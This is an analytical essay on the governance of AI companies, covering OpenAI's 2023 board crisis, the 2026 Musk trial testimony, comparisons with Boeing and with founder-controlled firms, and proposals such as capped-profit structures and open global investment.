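Sutskever supplied the case against Altman. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg Government), and *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he spent months gathering evidence. In autumn 2023, he sent secret memos to three fellow directors. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, The New Yorker, 2026) describes weeks of private discussion about whether Altman and Brockman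 were fit to run the company. In one memo, Sutskever worried about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". Toner and McCauley already distrusted Altman, and The New Yorker reports that they took the memos as confirmation.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, to a video call with the board. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had decided to dismiss him. Brockman was not at the meeting. The board said publicly that after a "deliberative review process" it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples.

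The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman later wrote that she was the only manager who had known about the dismissal in advance. Microsoft heard about a minute before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They wanted to keep him as president, but he resigned the same day. McCauley and other directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

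By Saturday, there were reports that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back. On Sunday, it instead appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive, and she returned to her old job. During these days, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to evidence from the later trial quoted by CBS News.

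On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati, signed a letter to the board. They threatened to follow the two men unless the board reinstated them, appointed two new lead independent directors and then resigned. They suggested Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe. Sutskever had announced that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's decision.

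Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, and by Wednesday he and Brockman had their jobs back. Taylor became chairman of a new board of three, with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and the board agreed to an investigation.

Microsoft then received a nonvoting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 as competition regulators took an interest in its relationship with OpenAI. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when three new directors also joined. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, later testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced.

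### The law-firm review and the 2026 testimony

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

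OpenAI presented WilmerHale's review as support for Altman, and the new board expressed full confidence in him. The reviewers accepted, however, that the old directors were entitled to dismiss him. Hardly anyone had claimed that they were obliged to, and a chief executive's conduct can justify removal without requiring it. The committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to a board that owed its existence to Altman's return, which is a reason to give more weight to the finding that the old directors had acted lawfully.

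Sworn accounts came out when Musk, an early funder and former director, took OpenAI and its leaders to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. He accused them of betraying the nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026), and a jury rejected his claims (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk runs a competing AI company, his lawyers wanted Altman to look untrustworthy, and lawyers on both sides asked questions designed to help their case. Still, the witnesses testified under oath, and some had no obvious wish to help Musk.

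Murati's evidence is probably the most useful, because she had reasons to criticise both sides. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a more specific accusation, that Altman told Murati OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Yet in 2023 she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors to explain their decision.

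Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board had given little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). He would not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reports.

These accounts agree that trust had collapsed but differ on who was to blame. It is also not entirely clear from them how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. Toner wrote soon afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. However, Aprill and colleagues note an apparent earlier conflict over a report Toner co-wrote, which described how the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to rush or circumvent their own safety reviews. McCauley testified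 that she doubted the board's oversight was meaningful just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

I think these accounts mostly fit together.

If the directors couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, they had no good way to judge whether the next model was safe. They could therefore have worried about safety without objecting to any particular product.

### The nonprofit form

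Fan and Nguyen argue that pairing a nonprofit with a for-profit business put people with different aims in charge of the same company, which led to friction on the board and eventually the attempt to remove Altman. They add that the board was not clearly accountable to anyone outside it and had no strong means of restraining a dominant chief executive. They also criticise the directors' conflicts of interest. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that arguably competed with OpenAI, though he described the two as collaborators. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, which Fan and Nguyen think made the board too uniform and too concerned with the distant future.

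The charge about effective altruism is weak. Fan and Nguyen show that two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had ties to the movement, but not that the ties affected their votes. Sutskever, who compiled the evidence against Altman, complained about his honesty. Fan and Nguyen's remedy, a law requiring AI startups to have a board safety committee, would not obviously have helped. If WilmerHale was right, the dispute wasn't about product safety, and a committee would have depended on the same executives for information.

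Their point about accountability is stronger. The directors had left three seats empty that only they could fill. Employees and investors who thought the board had made a terrible mistake couldn't vote it out, so they threatened to leave. The nonprofit form gave their opponents few options as well. Aprill and colleagues thought the departed directors might be able to sue if the new board neglected the mission, but doubted they would be willing to.

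Still, the legal structure did much of what its designers intended. It let four directors dismiss the chief executive of one of the world's most valuable startups without holding a majority of the capital or needing Microsoft's consent. Of Karnofsky's four conditions, the directors had formal power and had begun to show real engagement. The nonprofit form can't explain why their decision, though legally valid, became impossible to maintain within four days.

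### The directors' handling of the dismissal

The directors spent weeks preparing their case against Altman but seem to have planned much less for what would follow his dismissal. They had no permanent successor and went through two interim chief executives in three days. They expected Brockman to stay on as president after they had removed him as chairman and dismissed Altman, his closest colleague. They gave Microsoft, which supplied the computers, no time to respond. Sutskever, the only director with great standing among the researchers, had changed his mind by Monday morning.

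Above all, the directors didn't explain why they had dismissed Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, concludes that the board failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. The directors had Sutskever's memos and complaints from senior managers, but employees saw only a sentence about candour. Many must have found it easier to believe Altman, who was calling people, than directors they rarely met.

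The board's secrecy was partly defensible. If the directors had consulted widely, Altman would probably have found out and organised his supporters before the vote. Naming the managers who had complained would also have exposed them to Altman if he returned, as he did. It isn't clear that more openness would have worked. Murati knew first-hand about some of the conduct that troubled the board, and she still wanted Altman to stay. If the board couldn't keep her support, a fuller statement might not have won over hundreds of people who had no such experience of him.

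David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave some support to the decision to dismiss Altman. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour to testify on nonprofit governance and asked him to assume their version of the facts. In that version, Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely claimed that it didn't need one. Schizer testified that a nonprofit board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, and couldn't accept a chief executive who gave it incomplete information. His opinion depends on the facts he was given, but if they are roughly right, the directors had a sound reason to dismiss Altman, though they handled the dismissal badly.

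### The leverage of employees and Microsoft

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers a different explanation. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales on how listed companies lose their social commitments. If a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute, a shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, because her few shares won't decide the outcome. The directors expect this, so they adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". A founder worried about it can take power away from the shareholders.

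OpenAI gave a share of future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, and it couldn't operate without either. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can vote or sell. A superstakeholder has the same interest in profit and can also withhold skilled work or computing power. Salaried employees usually prefer a stable company to a risky one, because they could lose their jobs, but a large stake in future profits makes the risk more attractive.

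The timing made this leverage especially strong because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to outside investors. The sale, completed in February 2024, valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out and considered writing their existing holdings down to nothing. Employees therefore stood to lose a great deal of money if the board prevailed. Microsoft also had a financial stake, and Altman had once told an interviewer that Microsoft could effectively paralyse OpenAI's work by cutting off access to its servers.

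The employees and Microsoft had much more leverage together than apart. If the employees had quit without Microsoft's offer, they would have destroyed the value of their own shares and had to find new jobs, although their skills were in demand. The offer let them threaten to leave as a group and keep working with Altman. Microsoft could hardly have rebuilt OpenAI without them. The warnings in the purple box didn't help the board, because investors and employees had agreed to put the mission first but had never agreed to keep working with a board they didn't trust.

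The chapter's account of motives is openly speculative. Its anonymous student authors suggest

 that the directors, who had no shareholders to consult and little contact with daily work, misread how employees and Microsoft would react. That seems likely. It is harder to know how much the money mattered to the employees. They may also have admired Altman, feared for their projects or resented an unexplained decision, and a letter signed by nearly everyone puts pressure on the rest to sign. Aprill and colleagues remark that the protest might have meant more if the signatories had not had an interest in cashing in.

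Another board might have made Altman's dismissal last. A board with a respected successor, an understanding with Microsoft and the open support of senior managers would have had a better chance, particularly if it had acted when no share sale was pending. But it would have needed that support from people who had good reasons to refuse it. The directors' mistakes are therefore hard to separate from the leverage against them, which made careful preparation necessary but also made it difficult to prepare without Altman finding out.

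*Amoral Drift* considers two ways to reduce the leverage. A company could make some of its employees' share-based pay depend on meeting safety goals, although somebody would have to measure safety fairly, and the worst harm might appear long after the employees received their shares. It could also sell bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, and use the money to pay people who would otherwise want shares. Few investors would buy such bonds, at least in the amounts an AI developer needs.

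### An ordinary board with the same facts

Fan and Nguyen write that venture capital firms usually take seats on an ordinary startup's board and often hold most of the votes between them, while independent directors play a secondary role. On such a board, Microsoft would probably have had a seat, or at least allies, and would have heard the complaints about Altman long before a vote.

Investors also dislike being misled, and a board they controlled might have confronted Altman earlier, demanded better reporting or brought in a strong deputy. If it had decided to remove him, it could have lined up a successor and negotiated his departure with help from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Employees might still have protested, but they would have had less leverage without Microsoft's offer to hire them.

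An investor-controlled board is much less likely to have wanted to remove Altman. OpenAI's value had almost tripled in a year, and the complaints concerned candour and oversight rather than lost money. The directors could have kept him with little legal risk, because the business judgment rule would probably have protected them. Most plausibly, such a board would have handled a dismissal better but would not have attempted this one. Whether that counts in its favour depends on whether Altman's conduct endangered OpenAI's mission, which neither WilmerHale's review nor the trial settled.

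## The reply from conventional corporate governance

Directors of ordinary companies also meet only a few times a year and learn most of what they know from the chief executive. This gives defenders of conventional corporate governance two different replies to Karnofsky. One is that nonprofit boards aren't so unusual, because small groups of part-time directors also oversee banks, aircraft makers and drug companies, which can do great harm too. The other is that nonprofits lack shareholders, who give a company a clear aim, can replace its directors, and watch it closely because their own money is at stake.

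Of the two replies, the comparison with other boards supports keeping nonprofit boards, while the case for shareholders supports getting rid of them. And if ordinary boards do well only because they have shareholders, their success is not evidence that a board without shareholders will do well.

### What commentators argued after November 2023

In Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, written as the weekend of Altman's dismissal ended, the technology analyst Ben Thompson called it a myth that a company should be anything other than a for-profit corporation. He had already been nervous that Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, because he thought making money and answering to shareholders kept "messianic impulses" in check.

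Thompson conceded, though, that the board had no duty to make money and was doing its job when it dismissed a chief executive it thought was failing the mission. He had expected the lack of shareholders to leave Altman unconstrained, and he saw the irony that it had cost Altman the job. His remaining objections were mostly practical. He argued that a business partner can't safely rely on a company that doesn't care about profit, and that a board that depends on someone else's computers has no leverage. He was right about OpenAI's dependence on someone else's computers, but money would not have solved everything, and shareholders can't order engineers to stay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) warned that the staff revolt could embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular board decisions.

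The Economist criticised OpenAI's board but did not propose shareholder control as the remedy. *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* traced the problem to bylaws of January 2016, which let a majority of directors add or remove members. The first tax filings listed Altman, Musk and an employee, Chris Clark, as directors, and it was unclear how they had been chosen. From then on the board was "answerable only to itself". The magazine's editorial, *The fallout from the weirdness at OpenAI*, argued that no single organisation could develop AI, attract investors, assess the dangers and also keep humanity safe, and that the government should set the limits.

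*OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, published by the business school INSEAD in INSEAD Knowledge, came closer to Thompson's view. It held that the owners of a private company should set its mission and find able directors to take charge of it. It argued that in 2019 OpenAI should have given its for-profit subsidiary a separate mission and a separate board, perhaps with some of the same members. Instead, the independent directors, who had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit, became responsible for a business with investors and a promise to help its competitors. The article also says that no six people have the range of views and experience to decide how fast AI should develop. If so, an ordinary board of nine or ten would hardly do much better.

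Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School takes a position that fits neither reply. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws five lessons and "one dire warning" from the episode. Matteo Gatti reviewed the article for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, and explains why Tallarita expects profit to prevail over safety. Investors prefer companies that leave open the possibility of putting profit first, so a company with an airtight safety commitment will struggle to raise money. A competitor can also hire the company's staff without taking on its commitment, as Microsoft nearly did.

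Tallarita still thinks keeping the profit motive is more promising than trying to suppress greed. He wants AI companies to appoint directors with more varied viewpoints and more distance from one another than usual, and to reward them for putting in the time. But he doubts any board could switch off an AI system that had become uncontrollable. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his conclusion that governance innovations "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

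Thompson accepts almost all of the case for shareholders, INSEAD's writers accept part of it, and The Economist and Tallarita look to the state. None of them defends nonprofit boards by comparing them with ordinary ones. In *OpenAI storm*, the economist T. T. Ram Mohan did compare the two, and was critical of both. He noted that most commentators blamed OpenAI's mixture of profit and nonprofit entities, but he took the affair as evidence that private-sector boards in general can do little about broader social concerns.

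Thompson's view has more recent support from Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes their paper, which compares the two AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker formerly owned by Unilever. In all three, investors provide the capital but don't have the final say over how managers weigh profit against the social mission. Fried and Reiter see this as a danger to investors, though people who worry about AI may see it as the purpose of the arrangement.

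### Boeing and the duty of oversight

Boeing is a fair test of whether part-time boards can oversee dangerous products. Everyone understands that an aircraft maker must build safe aircraft, and regulators inspect its work. Boeing's directors included a former head of Continental Airlines and a man who had run General Electric's jet-engine business.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

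Public pension funds from New York and Colorado, which held Boeing shares, led a lawsuit in Delaware against the company's directors. They first used the shareholders' right to inspect a company's records, so they could describe what the board had and hadn't discussed. According to their complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the risks the audit committee handled were mainly financial. Safety wasn't a regular item on the board's agenda, the board hadn't told managers to report on it, and employees' complaints about it had no way of reaching the directors. When the board did hear about the 737 MAX, the subject was usually production, cost or sales.

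This changed little after the first crash. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. Their first call about the crash came almost four weeks afterwards, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they discussed an investigation of their own but decided to wait for the regulators to finish theirs, and a second aircraft crashed the next month.

The funds relied on the duty of oversight, which Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case of 1996. It is part of the duty of loyalty, and a breach is very hard to prove because shareholders must show bad faith. This means showing that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or had such a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. Almost every such claim failed for two decades, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed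 a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court reasoned that a company that makes only food has no more important risk to monitor than food safety.

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing and let the claim against its directors go ahead. She had to assume that the complaint's allegations were true, and no trial tested them because the two sides settled that November. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, while the directors paid nothing themselves and admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience of aviation or product safety, appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns, and keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, so these changes had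 not fixed Boeing's quality problems.

The comparison is no more convincing for banks and drug companies. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, recalls that most banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's mortgage losses because the duty of oversight doesn't make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Ten years later, it let a claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a small drug developer whose board contained experts and received regular reports on the company's most important clinical trial. According to the complaint, the reports showed that Clovis was breaking the trial's rules for counting successes, and the directors did nothing about it.

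These failures ended in court, so they don't show how often ordinary boards fail. Most aircraft land safely, but boards don't deserve most of the credit, because regulators certify the aircraft, outside investigators examine every crash, and airlines refuse to buy models they distrust. Ordinary boards do share the weaknesses Karnofsky described, as he suspected, and dangerous industries manage despite them because people outside the board do much of the checking.

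The Boeing case offers some evidence that shareholder oversight is useful. Outsiders with a few shares could obtain the board's papers, sue the directors and win changes to the board. Hardly anyone outside a nonprofit has such power over its directors. But Boeing's shareholders could use it only after 346 people had died, and the threat of such a suit had not made the directors ask about safety beforehand.

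The duty of oversight would probably be weaker still at an AI company. It mainly requires directors to make a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law, and Boeing and Blue Bell both worked under detailed safety regulations. Where the law has few rules on how to test an AI model, a court could easily treat a reckless release as a business risk, as one did with Citigroup's mortgages.

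### Risks that fall on other people

Shareholders do give directors a clear aim. The question is what happens when that aim conflicts with other people's safety.

Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion, and releasing a model without six more months of tests would add $20 billion to its value. The early release would also carry a 1 percent chance of an accident that bankrupts the company and costs everyone else $5 trillion. The shareholders have a 99 percent chance of gaining $20 billion and a 1 percent chance of losing $200 billion, so their expected gain is $17.8 billion. Everyone else has an expected loss of $50 billion. The release benefits the shareholders even though it is bad for the world, because limited liability caps their losses at the value of their shares.

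The numbers are invented, but the problem is what economists call a negative externality, a harm to people outside the transaction. Shareholders who watched more closely would make it worse, because they would press harder for the release. An investor who owns small stakes in hundreds of companies can also tolerate one of them taking a big risk.

Shareholders' interests give some protection against harms that a company would have to pay for, but much less against harms that are too large for any company to pay for or too hard to trace to the company responsible. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion in compensation, lost orders and other expenses, so its shareholders had a strong financial reason to want safe aircraft. An AI company whose product gives bad medical advice may likewise lose customers and have to pay damages.

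The business judgment rule gives directors some freedom to be more cautious than their shareholders would like. Gatti explains that they seldom use it because managers have many incentives to serve investors and no comparable incentive to protect the public. Managers are paid in shares, need to raise capital, and risk being replaced if someone buys the company, so investors can leave decisions to a board.

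Directors also have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner, they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so much higher than what their advisers said the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors other than price.

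### Founders who outvote everyone else

A week before Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference whether people would trust technology more if it came from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one person. The Economist reports that he was praising OpenAI and criticising Meta. His question matters for Thompson's argument because shareholders at several of the largest AI developers can't replace the directors.

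Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders of these companies because the companies have dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes. At Meta, which develops its own AI models, the shares sold to the public carry one vote each and those that Mark Zuckerberg holds carry ten. A person who holds all the ten-vote shares needs only about 9.1 percent of the company to outvote everybody else. Zuckerberg owns less than 15 percent of Meta and has about 61 percent of the votes. In 2019 a proposal for an independent chairman failed even though roughly two thirds of the outside shareholders' votes supported it.

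Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes, though they own a far smaller part of the company. Neither runs it day to day, but together they can elect or remove the whole board.

Whitehead describes the same arrangement at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has absorbed his AI developer, xAI. Under its plans for a stock-market listing, Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each, giving him a clear majority of the votes. SpaceX also intends to use an exemption that lets companies with a majority holder go without an independent board or pay committee. A new Nasdaq rule would add it to a major index after 15 trading days, so funds that track the index would have to buy its shares regardless of its governance.

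A serious defence of these arrangements is that a founder who can't be outvoted can spend years on research, or hold back a profitable model, without fear of dismissal. Whitehead accepts that investors' short-term demands and the cost of compliance drove some companies towards founder control. But the defence relies on the founder's character and gives up what Thompson wanted from shareholders, because nobody can remove a founder who turns out to be reckless. By Karnofsky's standards, Zuckerberg has power, engagement and responsibility, and a great deal of money to lose, but no one can dismiss him and he doesn't need anyone else's vote, as OpenAI's old directors did.

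### DeepMind and xAI

A developer inside a larger company is even less able to restrain its owner. When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. They then spent years negotiating for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had considered turning DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that many charities use. Under this plan, Alphabet would have kept funding the research and received an exclusive licence to the results, provided it didn't use them for purposes such as weapons or surveillance.

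The founders wanted this because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, as DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in April 2021. A council of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group.

DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 its parent waived about £1.1 billion of its debt. A sole shareholder that pays for everything has no obvious reason to give up control, and Alphabet's directors would have found it hard to explain doing so to Alphabet's investors. The founders could most easily have obtained binding terms before the sale, when Google still needed their consent.

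xAI's owners could drop their own commitment. Musk founded the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC, and Fan and Nguyen count it among the companies whose structures came from concern about AI safety. It had given up that status by May 2024, but the public learned of this only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. During part of that period Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and his lawyer was still describing xAI as a benefit corporation in May 2025.

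Losing benefit-corporation status may not have changed xAI's behaviour much, since the law requires so little of benefit corporations. But it shows that such a promise may not last long when the people who made it also hold the votes. A benefit corporation needs only its shareholders' approval to change its purpose, whereas a charity has to deal with an attorney general.

### The Lawfare case for nontraditional governance

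The law professors Brett McDonnell and Alan Rozenshtein start from the same externality in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), an essay for the legal site Lawfare. They argue that ordinary corporations are badly suited to restraining themselves when safety conflicts with profit, and they don't think regulation alone can fill the gap. Regulators know less than the companies and may come to share their outlook, research can move abroad, and governments in an arms race may become the most dangerous developers.

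McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that a pure nonprofit has trouble raising capital and holding its directors to account, and add that it might be too cautious. They trust benefit corporations even less, because a company can use the public interest as a pretext.

They saw more promise in the structure OpenAI then had and the one Anthropic was building. In both, investors could put in money, but people without a financial stake had, or would later have, the power to choose most of the directors. A benefit corporation changes only what the decision-makers are supposed to consider, not who they are. They cited the generally good record of foundation-owned European companies as some evidence that businesses can do well without answering to shareholders. Other groups could elect directors too. Employees do so in worker co-operatives and customers in credit unions, so AI safety organisations might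 choose some of an AI company's directors.

Defenders of conventional corporate governance worry mainly about competition. A careful company does the world little good if a less careful one builds the same system first, and investors and engineers may prefer the company that moves faster. The fear about investors now looks overstated. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, reports that Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025 and took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But investors may have put in money because they didn't expect the company's governance structure to cost them much, as Tallarita would predict.

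McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments could favour well-governed companies. A regulator could inspect their safety tests less often, give them preference for public contracts, or let them use a shared pool of patents and trade secrets. At the extreme, it could require every AI developer to hold a federal charter and revoke the charter of any that behaved dangerously. They would also let the government appoint one or a few directors, though never a majority, so that officials could learn what the company was doing and have some influence over it.

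Government-appointed directors are the strongest of these ideas, because they wouldn't depend on the chief executive or investors for their seats. Less frequent inspection is the weakest, because it would give up a check that works at least some of the time in return for a structure whose benefits nobody has yet demonstrated. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves warn that the greatest risk of unusual governance may be that it lulls regulators into doing too little.

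### Does the legal structure change what companies do?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, studied three companies with different legal structures in a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Google is an ordinary corporation. OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, so Lévesque describes each one's legal structure and compares its conduct with its stated mission, both between companies and, for OpenAI, over time. She ends by examining how outsiders could enforce the missions.

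She finds that all three companies, though structured differently, settle conflicts between mission and commercial interest in favour of commercial interest. Each has to keep raising money for increasingly expensive computing. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over those nine months, despite revenue of $33.2 billion.

According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Its latest safety index gave no company more than a C+. The four companies have different governance structures. Anthropic is a PBC with a trust, OpenAI is a PBC under a foundation, Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of an ordinary corporation, and Meta is controlled by its founder.

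Comparing three or four companies in the same industry can't show much about the effects of structure, however. The companies compete for the same engineers and customers, and this shared pressure may hide the effects of their structural differences. Lévesque's comparison is good evidence that no existing structure is enough to put the mission first. It is weaker evidence that structure makes no difference, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary corporation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* takes the opposite view and attributes the two companies' disputes over military contracts partly to their structures. OpenAI's board also acted against its investors' interests in 2023, although it couldn't make the decision last.

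Lévesque expects stock-market listings to weaken the missions further. But *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the announcement of her report, adds that a listing also gives outsiders new tools, because shareholders can campaign for changes and securities law makes a listed company disclose more. Boeing's pension funds used similar tools.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would welcome the listings. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies build artificial general intelligence while people and governments around the world buy their shares. He compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and Intelsat, through which many countries once jointly owned communications satellites. He calls his model very imperfect but thinks it more practical than these, especially if time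 is short, because companies, share markets and property law already exist. It would also give other countries a stake in the leading developer's success, and so less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

Besides shareholders, Bostrom's model relies on stronger corporate governance, a government framework for responsible development, and protection against a state that might seize foreigners' shares. Its main attraction is that it spreads profits that would otherwise go to a few founders, funds and employees, mostly in rich countries.

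It would do less about safety. In principle, giving everyone on Earth an equal share would remove the externality in the earlier example, because the owners would be the same people who suffered from an accident. But billions of people have no money to invest and would hold shares only if their governments bought them on their behalf. Millions of small shareholders would also have little reason to study a company's safety tests, since no single vote would decide anything. Dual-class shares would remove even that influence. An investor in Jakarta or Lagos who bought SpaceX shares would receive part of whatever xAI earned, but Musk would still choose the directors.

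## The proposal to swap the charity and the capped-profit company

Under OpenAI's 2019 design, a charity controlled a capped-profit company and was entitled to whatever that company earned above its investors' caps. A designer could instead put the capped-profit company in control of the charity and still give the charity the earnings above the caps.

The idea has some appeal after November 2023, when OpenAI's employees and Microsoft had enough leverage to undo a decision by the charity's board within days. A board chosen by the people who supply the labour, money and computers would be less likely to make a decision they would want to undo. The cap would still stop them from keeping all the gains from a technology that might transform the economy.

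### Two ways to do it

In the simpler version, investors and founders elect the company's board, as at an ordinary startup, and a contract gives the charity everything above the cap. The charity makes grants and has no say over the AI.

Alternatively, the charity could do the AI research under a capped-profit parent that funds it. A company can be the sole member of a Delaware nonprofit and elect its directors. The nondistribution constraint would prevent the parent from collecting the charity's profits, so it would have to pay a fair price for the research and make its own profit by selling products. DeepMind's founders wanted a similar exchange with Alphabet, though their aim was to escape its control.

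The directors of a charitable laboratory would owe a duty to its mission, and an attorney general could enforce that duty against the people building the models. The directors could also license a model to the parent on condition that the model pass certain safety tests before release. But the parent would have appointed the directors and could stop funding the laboratory, so the directors would find it hard to enforce that condition.

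Either way, the capped-profit company's investors would have the last word on when to release a model.

### What a cap does to investors' incentives

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company that caps their returns at 10 times their investment, or $100 billion. If the company eventually pays out $400 billion, the charity gets the other $300 billion. Now suppose the board is considering delaying a release for more safety tests, and the delay would cost the company $50 billion. The table shows who would bear that cost, in billions of dollars.

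| Payout without the delay | Payout with the delay | Investors' loss | Charity's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 350 | 0 | 50 |
| 120 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 30 | 50 | 0 |

The delay costs the investors nothing if the company is a huge success, but they bear the whole loss if it would pay out only $80 billion.

The board has to decide before it knows how successful the company will be. If there is a 20 percent chance of the $400 billion payout and an 80 percent chance of the $80 billion one, the investors' expected loss from the delay is $40 billion. They will oppose the delay almost as strongly as investors without a cap would. Capped investors are relaxed about delay only when they are confident of reaching the cap.

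OpenAI's caps were very high. The nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui, a co-author of Aprill and colleagues' study of OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft, like the first investors, had a cap of 100 times its investment, or $1 trillion on $10 billion. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), by the New York University legal scholar Gad Weiss, cites a press rumour of a lower cap, 20 times, on Microsoft's first $1 billion. With a cap of $1 trillion, Microsoft would have behaved like an ordinary investor in almost any likely future. But Chan Loui noted that new investors wanted the caps removed, which suggests they thought the caps might matter.

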